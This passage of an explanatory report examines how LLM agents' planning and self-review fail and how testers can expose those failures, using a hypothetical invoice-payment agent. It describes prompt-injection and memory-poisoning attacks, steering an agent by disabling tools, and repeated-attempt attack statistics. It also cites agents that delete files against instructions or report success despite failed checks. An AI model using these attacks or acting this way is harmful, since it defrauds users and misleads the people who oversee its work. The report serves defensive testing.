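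These results depend heavily on the attacker's access. Mao and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the agent's memory store and add a few entries, but cannot reach the backbone model. The ranking model also has to choose among candidate answers, which seems to require some control over the agent beyond its memory. For the invoice agent, the realistic attacker would be an employee or an intruder already inside the company's systems.

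A stranger could become such an attacker by finding another way to write to memory. Chu cites one method, MINJA, that planted entries through ordinary queries in 98.2% of attempts. That figure covers only the planting, so it cannot be used as the success rate of a whole attack like JailAgent.

### Planning errors that need no attacker

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, measured how often models plan badly when nobody is interfering. They tested 12 models on the benchmark, which has 4,209 cases in 22 domains. In 1,109 of the cases, the model had to write a complete plan, including its tool calls, before acting. A language model then judged each plan and recorded six types of error, several of which could appear in the same plan.

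| Error type | What it could look like in the invoice run | Share of complete plans, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding the goal | The agent plans to dispute the invoice when the user asked it to pay | 0.3–7.8% |
| Leaving the task incomplete | The plan omits the purchase-order check | 2.9–47.9% |
| Violating a constraint | The plan ignores a rule that large payments need approval | 16.4–50.0% |
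| Faulty logic | The agent pays first and checks the account afterwards | 6.3–45.1% |
| Misusing a tool | The agent treats a search of old payments as proof of the current account | 2.3–25.6% |
| Hallucination | The plan relies on an approval that nobody gave | 2.7–32.8% |

GPT-5 did best, producing correct plans in 74.5% of cases, while the weakest model did so in 8.4%. When the models received a partly completed run and only had to choose the next step or few steps, faulty logic was the most common error for every model, and constraint violations became less frequent. If the same pattern holds for the invoice agent, its first plan at step 3 is more likely to break a company rule, and its revision at step 6 is more likely to draw a bad inference from what it has found.

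Most of these errors are ordinary bugs until an outsider finds a way to exploit them. One way is to give the agent a task it should refuse. Sun and colleagues created 400 such tasks by removing essential information or adding contradictory constraints. GPT-5 refused 80% of the tasks with contradictory constraints but only 40% of those with missing information.

Suppose a company has just placed its first order with a supplier and has not yet recorded the supplier's bank account. The invoice agent cannot check the account on the invoice against a record, so a sound plan would have it ask a member of staff. If it plans to pay the account on the invoice without asking, it has made a planning error. When the invoice is genuine, the money still reaches the supplier, and the company might not notice the error for months. But anyone who learns about the new order can send a false invoice first and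 collect the payment. The attacker does not need to hide an instruction or change the agent's plan, because the plan is already flawed.

Broken tools may create similar openings. Sun and colleagues replaced the output of a necessary tool with an error and offered a working substitute. Models switched to the substitute in 37.7% to 78.0% of cases. In other cases, they retried the broken tool, used a different tool for some other action or declined to continue. An attacker who can make the supplier database unavailable might therefore steer the agent away from its usual check, depending on how the agent responds to the failure.

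Adding irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones also reduced the share of GPT-5's complete plans that were correct, from 77.3% to 55.4%. This could help an attacker who can publish tools in a catalogue the agent uses. The experiments didn't include any attacks, so the error rates show how often openings might occur, not how often someone could exploit them.

Sun and colleagues also had six of the models review their plans without guidance on the error types. Self-review improved complete plans for five of the six models but worsened decisions about the next step for five of the six.

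## Why does reflection miss errors, and how does it create new ones?

An agent that reviews its own work catches some bad plans. But self-review worsened next-step decisions for most of the models that Sun and colleagues tested, and the reflection prompt that Nakash and colleagues tried barely reduced attacks. This is partly because the reflection step is another call to a language model. It often reads the same text as the planning step, so that text can mislead both. Its mistakes can also spread, because the verdict feeds into the next cycle and the agent may save it for later tasks.

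### Misjudging progress, outcome or cause

*AgentDebug*, a project that traces failed runs back to the error that caused them, sorts agents' errors into five groups: memory, reflection, planning, action and the surrounding system. Its code repository, ulab-uiuc's *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures*, lists two errors under reflection. An agent can misjudge how much of the task it has finished, or misinterpret what an action achieved.

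The invoice agent looks up the account at step 5, and the two accounts do not match. If the review at step 8 still counts the bank check as done because the agent did the lookup, the agent misjudges its progress. It misinterprets an outcome if it takes having successfully prepared the payment at step 7 as evidence that the account is correct.

The project also provides 200 expert-annotated failed runs: 100 from ALFWorld, 50 from GAIA (a benchmark of questions for general-purpose assistants) and 50 from WebShop (a simulated online shop). When AgentDebug gave agents feedback on the root cause of a failure, their task success rose by up to 26% in relative terms. Some agents can evidently recover once they know the cause, so finding it may be the harder part.

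Agents are especially likely to misjudge their progress on long tasks. *AgentSpec* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, found that many failures came from losing track of the task. The agents misread their own history, confused completed work with the current objective and fell into loops.

*BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can review a completed run. It collected 1,821 recorded runs across six task types, including text games, simulated science experiments, shopping and group travel planning. Two AI models annotated the failures in each run, and a human expert settled disagreements about the important ones. Huang and colleagues then asked two other models whether a run contained a failure worth addressing, where it occurred and what had gone wrong.

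| Question | Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the run contain a failure worth addressing? | Correct answers | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| At which steps did it occur? | Average overlap between the steps the model named and the annotated steps | 46.0% | 56.9% |
| What kind of failure was it, given the correct steps? | Correct answers | 45.1% | 55.8% |
| All three questions in sequence | Runs passed | Under 30% | Under 30% |

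The models detected failures far more reliably than they explained them. The 94% figures probably overstate how well they detected failures, because Huang and colleagues selected runs that contained new examples of failure. A model that always answered "yes" would have done well on the first question. A company's review step has a harder task because most invoices are genuine and it has to find the few that are not.

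On group travel planning, which is closer to office work than a text game is, the models were better at locating failures than they were overall, but worse at noticing and explaining them. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1 answered the first question correctly for 60% and 66% of these runs, and identified the kind of failure in 25% and 37%. Newer models may do better.

A wrong diagnosis can do more damage than a missed error because the agent acts on it. Suppose the invoice agent notices during its review that the bank accounts differ and concludes that the supplier's record is out of date. At step 9, it replaces the account on record with the attacker's. This change makes the current payment look legitimate and sends later ones to the attacker as well.

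### Repeating the same failure

In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) tested the open-source agent frameworks TaskWeaver, MetaGPT and AutoGen, each on 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling. They ran every task with both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. The three researchers read the logs of those failures and sorted the causes into planning, execution and response.

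One of the planning failures was failed self-refinement, in which an agent cannot learn from its errors and repeats the same failed sub-tasks in an endless loop. In a related failure at the response stage, an agent tries various approaches until it runs out of permitted rounds. In one example, an agent could not find a column of data because the column's name contained an extra space. It then tried to retrieve the whole row, got an empty result and kept failing until it reached the limit. Each error message showed that an attempt had failed, but the agent never worked out that the name was wrong.

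Lu and colleagues do not report how many of the 104 failures were loops, so their study does not show how common loops are. It does show that repetition can have different causes. An agent may repeat an identical action, as in an example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), where a click fails and the agent retries it for several more steps. An agent may also change the action but keep the false assumption behind it, as in the column example. A simple rule that stops an agent after several identical actions would catch only the first kind of loop.

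Reflection can also fail to detect that a task is finished, so the agent keeps working. A developer surveyed in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) described agents that solved a task and then kept calling outside services until they hit the services' usage limits.

An outsider can also trigger repetition, as Zhou and Wang did when they made agents keep rechecking their work. An invoice that makes the payment agent do the same could delay payments to other suppliers or run up a large bill.

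Limiting the number of rounds caps the resources an agent uses, and can do so without losing much useful work. When Lu and colleagues tested TaskWeaver, no task succeeded within two rounds, success rose rapidly between three and ten, and additional rounds helped only marginally. They recommend stopping early when the system detects a repeated, unresolved error.

But a tester also needs to know what the agent does when it reaches the limit. If the invoice agent passes the case to a member of staff, the attacker has caused a delay. If it pays using its latest draft, an attacker who can keep the review from finishing can bypass it.

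### When the critic shares the planner's blind spots

Many systems use the same backbone model to write and criticise a plan, because a single model is cheaper and simpler to run. If a planted document misleads that model during planning, the model may also judge the resulting plan reasonable during review. Wang calls this the correlated-agent blind spot. *PlanFlip*, a single-author preprint, tests for it in a system with a planner, an executor that uses simulated tools, and a critic. The critic labels the result "aligned", "drifted" or "unsafe" and scores how far it deviates from the goal.

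The attacker can add text to the planner's input, for example through a retrieved document, but cannot see inside the model. Wang used four kinds of planted text: one replaced the goal, one changed the order of the sub-tasks, one supplied false facts and one gave the planner a false role. The experiment comprised 3,479 runs across nine models and four tasks (a financial report, medical information, coding help and a travel plan).

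*PlanFlip* defines its "attack success rate" as the share of plans that the critic labelled drifted or unsafe. GPT-5 had the highest rate, 68%, and Wang concludes from this that more capable models are more vulnerable. But by that definition, GPT-5's critic flagged 68% of the attacked plans, which could just as easily show that GPT-5 is good at reviewing.

The plans are better evidence. Wang measured how much each attacked plan differed from an ordinary one, then compared several ways to detect the attack. The ranges below cover the four kinds of planted text.

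| Backbone model | Change in the plan | Flagged by the system's critic | Flagged by the same model in a separate self-critique | Flagged by comparison with another model's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 48–75% | 30–97% | 55–100% | 61–92% |
| GPT-4o | 45–67% | 0–5% | 0–10% | 43–89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69–77% | 0% | 30–100% | 80–100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

GPT-4o's results best fit the idea of a shared blind spot. Its plans changed considerably under attack, but neither form of self-review flagged more than a tenth of them. Some of that change was normal variation, since its plans differed by 14% to 40% even without an attack, depending on the task.

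Wang therefore used DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B to score how well the plans served the user's goal. Ordinary plans scored 1.00. Attacked plans that the critic had approved scored 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama-3.3-70B, so the critic did miss real deviations.

The results for Llama-3.3-70B weaken the explanation that reflection misses errors because of the shared model. As a judge, Llama gave low scores to plans from its own system that the critic, running on the same model, had passed. In the separate self-critique, it flagged 30% to 100% of attacked plans, although the paper's text gives the figure as 0%. The reviewer's input and the way the system asks for a verdict may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

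*PlanFlip* recommends mixing models, but it never tests a planner and critic that use different ones. In every run, all three parts of the system shared a model. Only an added check compares the plan with another model's. A model from a different family writes its own plan for the same goal, and the check flags the original if the two differ by more than 40%.

This check detected many more attacks on GPT-4o, but the second model's input also left out the planted text. A fresh copy of GPT-4o with a clean input might have done as well. Wang would have needed to test that copy to separate the benefit of a different model from that of a clean input.

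The check also flagged every plan from DeepSeek-R1, although the attacks had not changed any of them. At least for that model, the check seems to have detected an ordinary difference in how two models plan. The lack of any change is odd, because other models' plans varied even without an attack. Wang concludes that DeepSeek-R1 resisted every attack. That may be right, but a fault in the test that recorded an empty plan each time would produce the same figures.

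An agent and a reviewer that use the same model could plausibly share blind spots, and the GPT-4o results give some support for this. But the preprint does not show that same-model review always misses errors, or that using a second model fixes the problem. A company could have another developer's model review the invoice agent's work and still gain little if that model also reads the attacker's attachment and accepts its explanation.

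### Verdicts that do not bind

A correct verdict protects the agent only if it changes what the agent does. In many agents, the review adds text to the context, where the backbone model weighs it against everything else and can ignore it. Huang and colleagues call one such failure feedback blindness, in which an agent takes the wrong action despite an explicit warning.

The same can happen to an instruction the agent received at the start. In another example from *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a user tells an agent not to modify sensitive system files. Later, the agent writes and runs a script that deletes one, even though the instruction is still in its context.

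A stricter design checks the verdict in ordinary code, so that the software cannot call the payment tool without an approval. But developers surveyed in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* reported that approval gates and verification checkpoints can fail if the workflow logic is faulty. One respondent also described agents that report success even when compilation or validation checks have failed. A person who reads only the agent's final message would then miss the failure, even though the check detected it.

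A verdict can also come too late to be useful. In *PlanFlip*, the critic reviews the executor's outputs as well as the plan, so its verdict comes after the sub-tasks have run. This did no harm in the experiment because the tools were simulated, but an agent with a real payment tool would already have sent the money.

The invoice agent reviews its work at step 8, makes corrections at step 9, fills in the amount and account at step 10, and pays at step 11. Unless the software ties the approval to that exact amount and account, the agent can approve one payment and make a different one. A tester who reads the review would find a sensible judgement about a draft and could easily miss the later change.

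### Lessons that outlast the run

A wrong verdict normally affects one run, but it can affect many if the agent saves it as a lesson. To test how past failures shape later behaviour, Huang and colleagues gave an agent a recorded run containing a particular failure, sometimes followed by runs without that kind of failure. They then placed the agent just before a point where a similar failure would occur and recorded whether it avoided the mistake.

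The six learning methods tested, including Reflexion, generally helped agents avoid the failure more often than a ReAct agent that carried nothing over between runs. But agents forgot early lessons as other runs accumulated, and a lesson from one context could worsen performance in another. Only fully correct reflections were strongly associated with avoiding the failure. Each model passed all three review questions in fewer than 30% of runs, so many of the lessons stored from such models would probably be partly wrong.

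Agents can't solve this by keeping their full history in context. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) found that the full failed runs and reflections from 165 GAIA tasks would take up more than ten times the context window of its main model, Qwen3.6-27B. An agent therefore has to select or condense its experience, and either can lose the detail that made a lesson correct. For example, it might keep "this supplier changed banks" but lose "a member of staff confirmed the change by telephone".

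Suppose the invoice agent stops a payment because the bank account on the invoice differs from the one on record, and an employee approves it after confirming that the supplier has moved banks. The agent then saves a lesson that mismatches from this supplier mean the record is out of date. The lesson fits what happened, but if a criminal later sends a false invoice in the supplier's name, it gives the agent a reason to accept it.

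An attacker might also create the lesson deliberately, since the MINJA attack showed that ordinary queries can plant entries in some agents' memory. For the attack to work, the lesson must stay in memory until a relevant task, enter the agent's context and change its decision. The forgetting that Huang and colleagues observed would sometimes prevent this.

Planted lessons are especially hard to test for because a lesson may enter the agent's memory in one run and cause a failure in another, perhaps weeks later. Testers often reset a system between attempts so that one test does not affect the next, but a reset that clears the agent's memory also removes the evidence of the planted lesson.

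However, there is good evidence that memory can help. In *BrainMem* (2026), a study of simulated household tasks with GPT-4o as the planner, adding structured memory reduced failures from 131 to 75 and eliminated errors related to reflection. The method in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, which has an agent repair its own mistakes and retain what it learned, raised accuracy on GAIA from 38.8% to 55.8%. These tasks had no attacker, so the results show the value of lessons from experience that no one has tampered with. The same memory could make a false lesson more influential, because the agent has learned to use what it stores.

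### When reflection helps

Reflecting before an action has an advantage when the action cannot be undone. In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reviews each plan before carrying it out. The reviewer looks for three kinds of planning error: failing to check every constraint, choosing an unsuitable tool and checking content too superficially. If problems arise during execution, the agent writes a new plan and reviews that too.

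The researchers built the list of errors from the agent's own runs. They ran it three times on each of a set of practice tasks and kept the tasks on which it both succeeded and failed. A language model compared the runs to identify the planning errors that led to failure, and the researchers refined the list by hand. The practice tasks did not overlap with the benchmarks for the final tests.

PreFlect was compared with Reflexion and Self-Refine in the same agent framework, on 165 GAIA tasks and 100 questions from SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge.

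| Review method | GAIA success, GPT-4.1 | GAIA success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Wrong SimpleQA answers, GPT-4.1 | Wrong SimpleQA answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 50.3% | 16 | 18 |
| Reflexion | 49.7% | 52.7% | 20 | 22 |
| Self-Refine | 49.7% | 50.9% | 18 | 17 |
| PreFlect | 58.2% | 59.4% | 15 | 13 |

PreFlect improved GAIA results by 9 to 12 percentage points, while the older methods gained less than 4. With GPT-4.1, it increased the cost of the GAIA test by only about 18%, from $46.31 to $54.48. Much of the gain depended on its list of planning errors. With GPT-4.1, success fell from 58.2% to 50.3% without the list, and to 51.5% without the ability to replan during a task.

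*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* found that several ways of improving agents, including a prompt to reconsider before acting, work better when the model receives a list of 15 to 30 failure types drawn from the agent's own traces. This finding and *PreFlect*'s results suggest that a general request to check for mistakes doesn't tell the model enough about what a mistake would look like.

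The SimpleQA results also show how reflection can create errors. With GPT-4.1, Reflexion increased correct answers from 72 to 79 and wrong answers from 16 to 20, while unanswered questions fell from 12 to 1. Reflection led the agent to answer questions it would otherwise have left unanswered, and some of those answers were wrong. The differences are small for a test of 100 questions, but the same pattern appeared with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

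More correct answers may justify a few extra mistakes on a quiz, but when the invoice agent leaves a question unanswered, that can mean holding a payment until someone checks it. A review method might raise the overall completion rate partly by pushing doubtful payments through, and this would count as an improvement on a benchmark that measures only completed tasks.

PreFlect's reviewer also found a risk in 74% of the plans it examined. That rate may be acceptable when the agent revises the plan and continues, but it would be far too high if each warning went to a member of staff. Some of those plans would presumably have worked. About 65% of the errors it identified were failures to check a constraint, the kind of error the invoice agent makes when it omits the bank check. But a reviewer that looks for missing checks would find nothing wrong with a plan that keeps the check and explains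 away its result.

The PreFlect results do not measure resistance to attack. The experiments that measure it suggest that a review needs evidence the attacker did not supply. In the anchoring study, attacks succeeded less than half as often when the agents received all the contrary evidence their tools could return. The review at step 8 can therefore protect the company if it compares the account in the final payment with the supplier's record as it stood before the run, and if the software blocks the payment when they differ. If the review covers only the agent's history, that history will already contain the attacker's explanation for the mismatch. The review may well approve the payment, and the written approval would make the run look safer than if nobody had reviewed it.

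## Why do ordinary tests need so many runs to expose these failures?

In an ordinary end-to-end test of the invoice agent, the tester sends an invoice with a false claim about the supplier's bank account and checks whether the money goes to the wrong place. A planning failure shows up only if every later step also turns out as the attacker needs. A weakness that affects one plan in five may therefore produce a wrong payment in fewer than two runs out of a hundred, and a tester with a few days may never see one.

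### Why the chances multiply

The attack on the invoice agent needs four things to happen in turn. The probabilities below are invented for illustration:

| What has to happen | Chance, given everything above it |
|---|---|
| The agent reaches step 6 with both the attacker's claim and the mismatched bank account in its context | 0.3 |
| The revised plan adopts the false claim | 0.2 |
| The review at step 8 leaves the plan in place | 0.5 |
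| The agent pays the attacker's account | 0.5 |

Each figure is a conditional probability, the chance of an event given that everything before it has happened. The chance that all four happen in one run is their product:

$$p = 0.3 \times 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.015$$

A tester can't replace these figures with each step's average rate, because early events in a run change the odds of later ones. In the anchoring study, feedback corrected distorted plans much less often in the second round than in the first. Applying the first-round rate twice would give a correction rate of 71% after two rounds, but the measured rates give 53%.

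*Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of false memories planted in agents, calculates attack success by multiplying the share of attempts that write the false memory, the share of those memories that the agent later retrieves, and the share of retrieved memories that it uses. Unlike their product, the three separate rates show which step let the attack through.

The first factor is the easiest to overlook because a run that never reaches the vulnerable state looks the same as one in which the agent resisted. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) found this problem in WASP, a benchmark for web agents. One of WASP's ordinary tasks was to post a fixed comment on a software issue, which the agent could do without reading the description that contained the attack. The researchers changed the task so that the right comment depended on the description, which forced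 the agent to read it.

The same confusion can distort tests of ability. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) examined agents on long security tasks. Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failures occurred before it had obtained the information it needed to reuse later, which at first made it seem bad at reusing information. The paper recommends reporting two rates, one for all runs and one for the runs that reached the point being tested.

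### How many runs a tester needs

If each run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ runs all fail is $(1-p)^n$. A tester who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success has to bring that down to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p = 0.015$, the answer is 198.2, so the tester needs 199 runs. When $p$ is small, $3/p$ is a good approximation.

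The tester can reduce this number by starting later in the run, by counting an earlier event as a success, or by doing both:

| Where the test starts | What counts as a success | Chance per run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives | Payment to the attacker | 0.015 | 199 |
| The invoice arrives | The plan adopts the false claim | 0.06 | 49 |
| Step 6, with the claim and mismatch in context | Payment to the attacker | 0.05 | 59 |
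| Step 6, with the claim and mismatch in context | The plan adopts the false claim | 0.2 | 14 |

Counting adopted claims requires access to the trace, and starting at step 6 requires a snapshot, a saved state of the agent from which the tester can run a single step repeatedly. Black-box testers have neither, so they still need the 199 runs.

The 14 runs prove less than the 199 would, because they show only that the planning step is weak. They don't show that an outsider can get the agent into that state, that the review will miss the bad plan, or that any money will move. A company might reasonably want to see a complete attack before it pays for an expensive fix, but a tester who knows that the planning step is weak has a much better idea of where to focus the remaining runs.

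Software can run 199 invoices overnight, but those runs test only one version of one attack. A tester who wants to try 20 versions of the false claim, each as effective as the one in the example, would need 3,980 full runs to test them all this thoroughly, or 280 runs starting from step 6. Most versions will probably be less effective and need more runs, and the tester doesn't know $p$ in advance.

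The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Runs are not independent if the agent saves a lesson from one and reads it in the next. A small set of runs can also be misleading by chance. In one study that used the search algorithm Go-Explore to attack an agent, results varied eightfold between random seeds.

### What a clean result means

With the illustrative figures, a tester who has time for 50 full runs has a 47% chance of seeing no wrong payments and so missing the weakness.

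The same formula, solved for $p$, gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 50 clean runs, this limit is about 5.8%. If the true rate were any higher, 50 clean runs would occur less than 5% of the time. At a rate of 5.8%, an attacker who sent 12 invoices would have about an even chance of being paid at least once. The tester would need 299 clean runs to lower the limit to 1%, and 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%.

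A clean end-to-end result is even weaker evidence about the planning step. In the example, the other three factors multiply to 0.075, so even with a limit of 5.8% on the complete attack, the planning step could adopt the false claim up to 78% of the time. The review and the final payment step may be stopping most of these bad plans, but the company would not know how much it depends on them and might remove the review to save money.

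Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the developer's report on its tests of the new model) describes a test in which the model used a web browser in 129 simulated environments. The attacker had ten attempts in each, and none succeeded with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. If we treat the 129 environments as a random sample, this result gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the share of similar environments where an attack would succeed within ten attempts.

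Anthropic selected environments in which the agent always sees the attack, so the result does not depend on runs in which the agent missed it. But the bound applies only to attacks and environments like those tested. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments when the model used extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting).

### What happens when attackers try again

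An attacker can usually send more than one invoice. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much repeated attempts help. CAISI tested an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AgentDojo benchmark. It chose five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious script or forwarding a login code, and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25.

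That is a large increase, but much smaller than the formula predicts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would almost never all fail. Later figures have the same pattern. They come from Anthropic's card, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and from a report by VentureBeat on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. The last column is a calculation from the one-attempt rate:

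| Model tested | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Success within that number | Predicted if all attempts had the same independent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | 80% | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
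| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |

The tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the models. The shortfall probably arises because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy scenarios, while further attempts in the hard ones achieve little.

Anthropic's results for Opus 5 operating a graphical interface with extended thinking are an extreme case. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. A tester who ran one randomly chosen scenario 200 times would have had a 1 in 14 chance of picking the vulnerable one. If the attempts had been simple repeats, a tester who ran each scenario 14 times, for 196 runs in total, would have found the weakness about two-thirds of the time.

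If the tester draws a new invoice at random for each of the 199 runs, the formula still works with the average success rate, even when some invoices are far more dangerous than others. But 199 runs of the same invoice may only show that this one is harmless.

Because of this variation, the same test can also produce very different headline figures. When Opus 5 wrote code with extended thinking, 0.56% of attacks succeeded, but at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic publishes both rates. VentureBeat compared safety documents published up to May 2026 and found that OpenAI, Google and Meta did not show how success changed with the number of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes that model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it reports.

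Real attackers also revise an attack when it fails, which can help more than repeating it. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for the Sonnet model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others. Success rose from 11% with the best existing attack to 81% with the new attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) also tested revised attacks, using seven web agents and 1,024 tasks. The original attacks succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, and allowing up to 64 attempts with revisions raised the range to between 31% and 95%. Fifty clean runs with an unchanged attack therefore put no upper limit on a persistent attacker's success rate.

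A large enough test tends to find a successful attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model. Few companies could pay for a test on that scale. However, Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking, and each new attempt gives the defender another chance to notice them.

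### Attacks that begin but do not finish

The last factor in the example is the chance that an agent with a corrupted plan carries it out. Agents can fail at an attacker's task for the same reasons they fail at legitimate ones, and an end-to-end test then counts the run as safe.

WASP (2025) counted diverted agents and completed attacks separately, and its results show how large this effect can be. An agent built on GPT-4o-mini left the user's task in 45 of 84 tests but never completed the attacker's. One built on OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates of both diversion and completion, yet it finished only about one in five of the attacks it began. Diverted agents sometimes clicked on irrelevant parts of a page while their written reasoning still concerned the attacker's goal. WASP calls this "security through incompetence".

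These agents used models that are now old, and the benchmark has become less informative. *ceLLMate* (2025) concluded that WASP's fixed attacks were too weak to test defences properly because newer models had learned to resist them. The paper was testing a system that restricts what a web agent can do, so it replaced the agent with scripts that carried out the attacker's actions directly. Every earlier step of the attack was then certain to succeed, and only the final barrier was tested. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) kept WASP's attacks but counted an attack as successful whenever the agent was diverted. Its defence still blocked all of them, which is better evidence than counting only completed attacks would have given.

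*T-MAP* (2026) provides newer figures on unfinished attacks, though it used harmful requests from a malicious user, not injections. It sorted the outcomes into refusals, tool errors, partly completed requests and fully completed requests. The main target was an agent based on GPT-5-mini. One automated method for improving the requests ignored the traces of earlier runs. The agent refused 23% of the best requests this method found and fully carried out 33%. It started work on the other 44% but did not finish.

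The T-MAP method also used the traces to identify why attacks had stalled. With the same number of attempts, it raised the share of fully completed requests to 58%. A tester who discards unfinished attacks as failures may lose the best evidence of how to complete one.

An agent can also appear safe because it does nothing. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo, and no attack succeeded under the default instructions. The traces showed that the agent had often put off financial actions when it lacked details, so the researchers told it to act without asking for clarification. The benchmark's strict check could also hide attacks because it required every detail of the attacker's goal to be correct. If a hijacked agent sent money to the wrong account, the check counted the attack as a failure, even though a real company would still have lost the money.

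*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a small study of robots, found two other outcomes that a narrow test could miss. In one case, false information convinced an agent that a fridge was broken, but the agent could not carry out the alternative action, so the attacker stopped the legitimate task without getting the agent to complete another. Under a different attack, the agent broke the target objects and then returned to its original task every time. A tester who checked only whether the agent returned to that task would have missed the damage.

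As agents improve, their incompetence is less likely to mask a vulnerability. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tested agents controlling robot arms, the overall attack success rate for GPT-6 Astra rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort. But indirect injections varied less than the other attacks, succeeding between 82% and 91% of the time in all five settings tested. At those rates, a tester would need only two runs for a 95% chance of seeing a success, so not every failure takes hundreds of runs to expose.

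*BrowseSafe++* complicates the explanation further. Revised attacks that only needed to change the agent's answer succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 41% of tasks, while those that had to change something in an application succeeded in 8%. For Kimi K2, the rates were 97% and 91%. If incompetence were the main reason for failed actions, the gap should be largest for the least capable agents, but it was much wider for Sonnet 5 than for Kimi K2. Sonnet 5 may be more cautious about actions than about answers. An end-to-end success rate does not distinguish caution from incompetence, but the difference matters to a company because incompetence is likely to disappear with the next model.

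Longer tasks give an attack more chances to fail. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on the failures of LLM agents and found that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer. Agents that did well on separate sub-tasks did not reliably complete the whole task. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps would produce this pattern. If errors were independent and the agent never recovered from one, an agent that completes each step correctly 95% of the time would finish 60% of ten-step tasks and 36% of twenty-step tasks.

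The same arithmetic applies to attacks with several stages. The longest of CAISI's five harmful tasks required the agent to e-mail out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send a ransom demand. This attack had a low success rate, but CAISI warned against dismissing it because a single success would be very damaging.

A company that relies on such a low rate may lose that protection when it upgrades the backbone model. Suppose a new model raises the invoice agent's chance of completing a corrupted plan from 0.5 to 0.95, and nothing else changes. The success rate of the complete attack then rises from 1.5% to almost 2.9%, even though the planning and reflection steps are no weaker than before.

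## Why is the cause of a failure hard to see once it has happened?

A tester who gets an agent to make a wrong payment still has to work out which step caused it. This matters because a stricter payment tool may not help if the fault is in the plan. The step can be hard to find because the agent may have made the mistake that led to the failure long before anything looked wrong, and each later step may follow sensibly from the one before. People and language models often fail to find such mistakes even with the full trace, and many testers see much less.

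### The distance between cause and symptom

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured the distance between a failure's cause and its first visible sign in agents that write code and run commands in a terminal. They studied 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three scaffolds. Human annotators marked three points in each run: the decisive error, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first visible sign of trouble. The median positions of these points were step 7, about step 12 and about step 16. An investigator who starts at the first visible sign will often be looking at steps well after the cause.

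Longer runs have more steps to search for the cause of a failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,140 failed runs in coding, travel planning, web browsing and other tasks, with an average of 156 recorded steps per run. Annotators found the root cause a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28% of runs more than 100 steps followed it. These figures count the steps the agent took after the error, not how long the error stayed hidden.

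In one of the travel-planning runs, an agent mistook nightly lodging prices for the total price of a two-night stay. In a later check, the agent corrected an arithmetic error in the food and activity budget but did not correct the lodging total. A tester who saw that correction in the trace might reasonably conclude that the agent's review worked.

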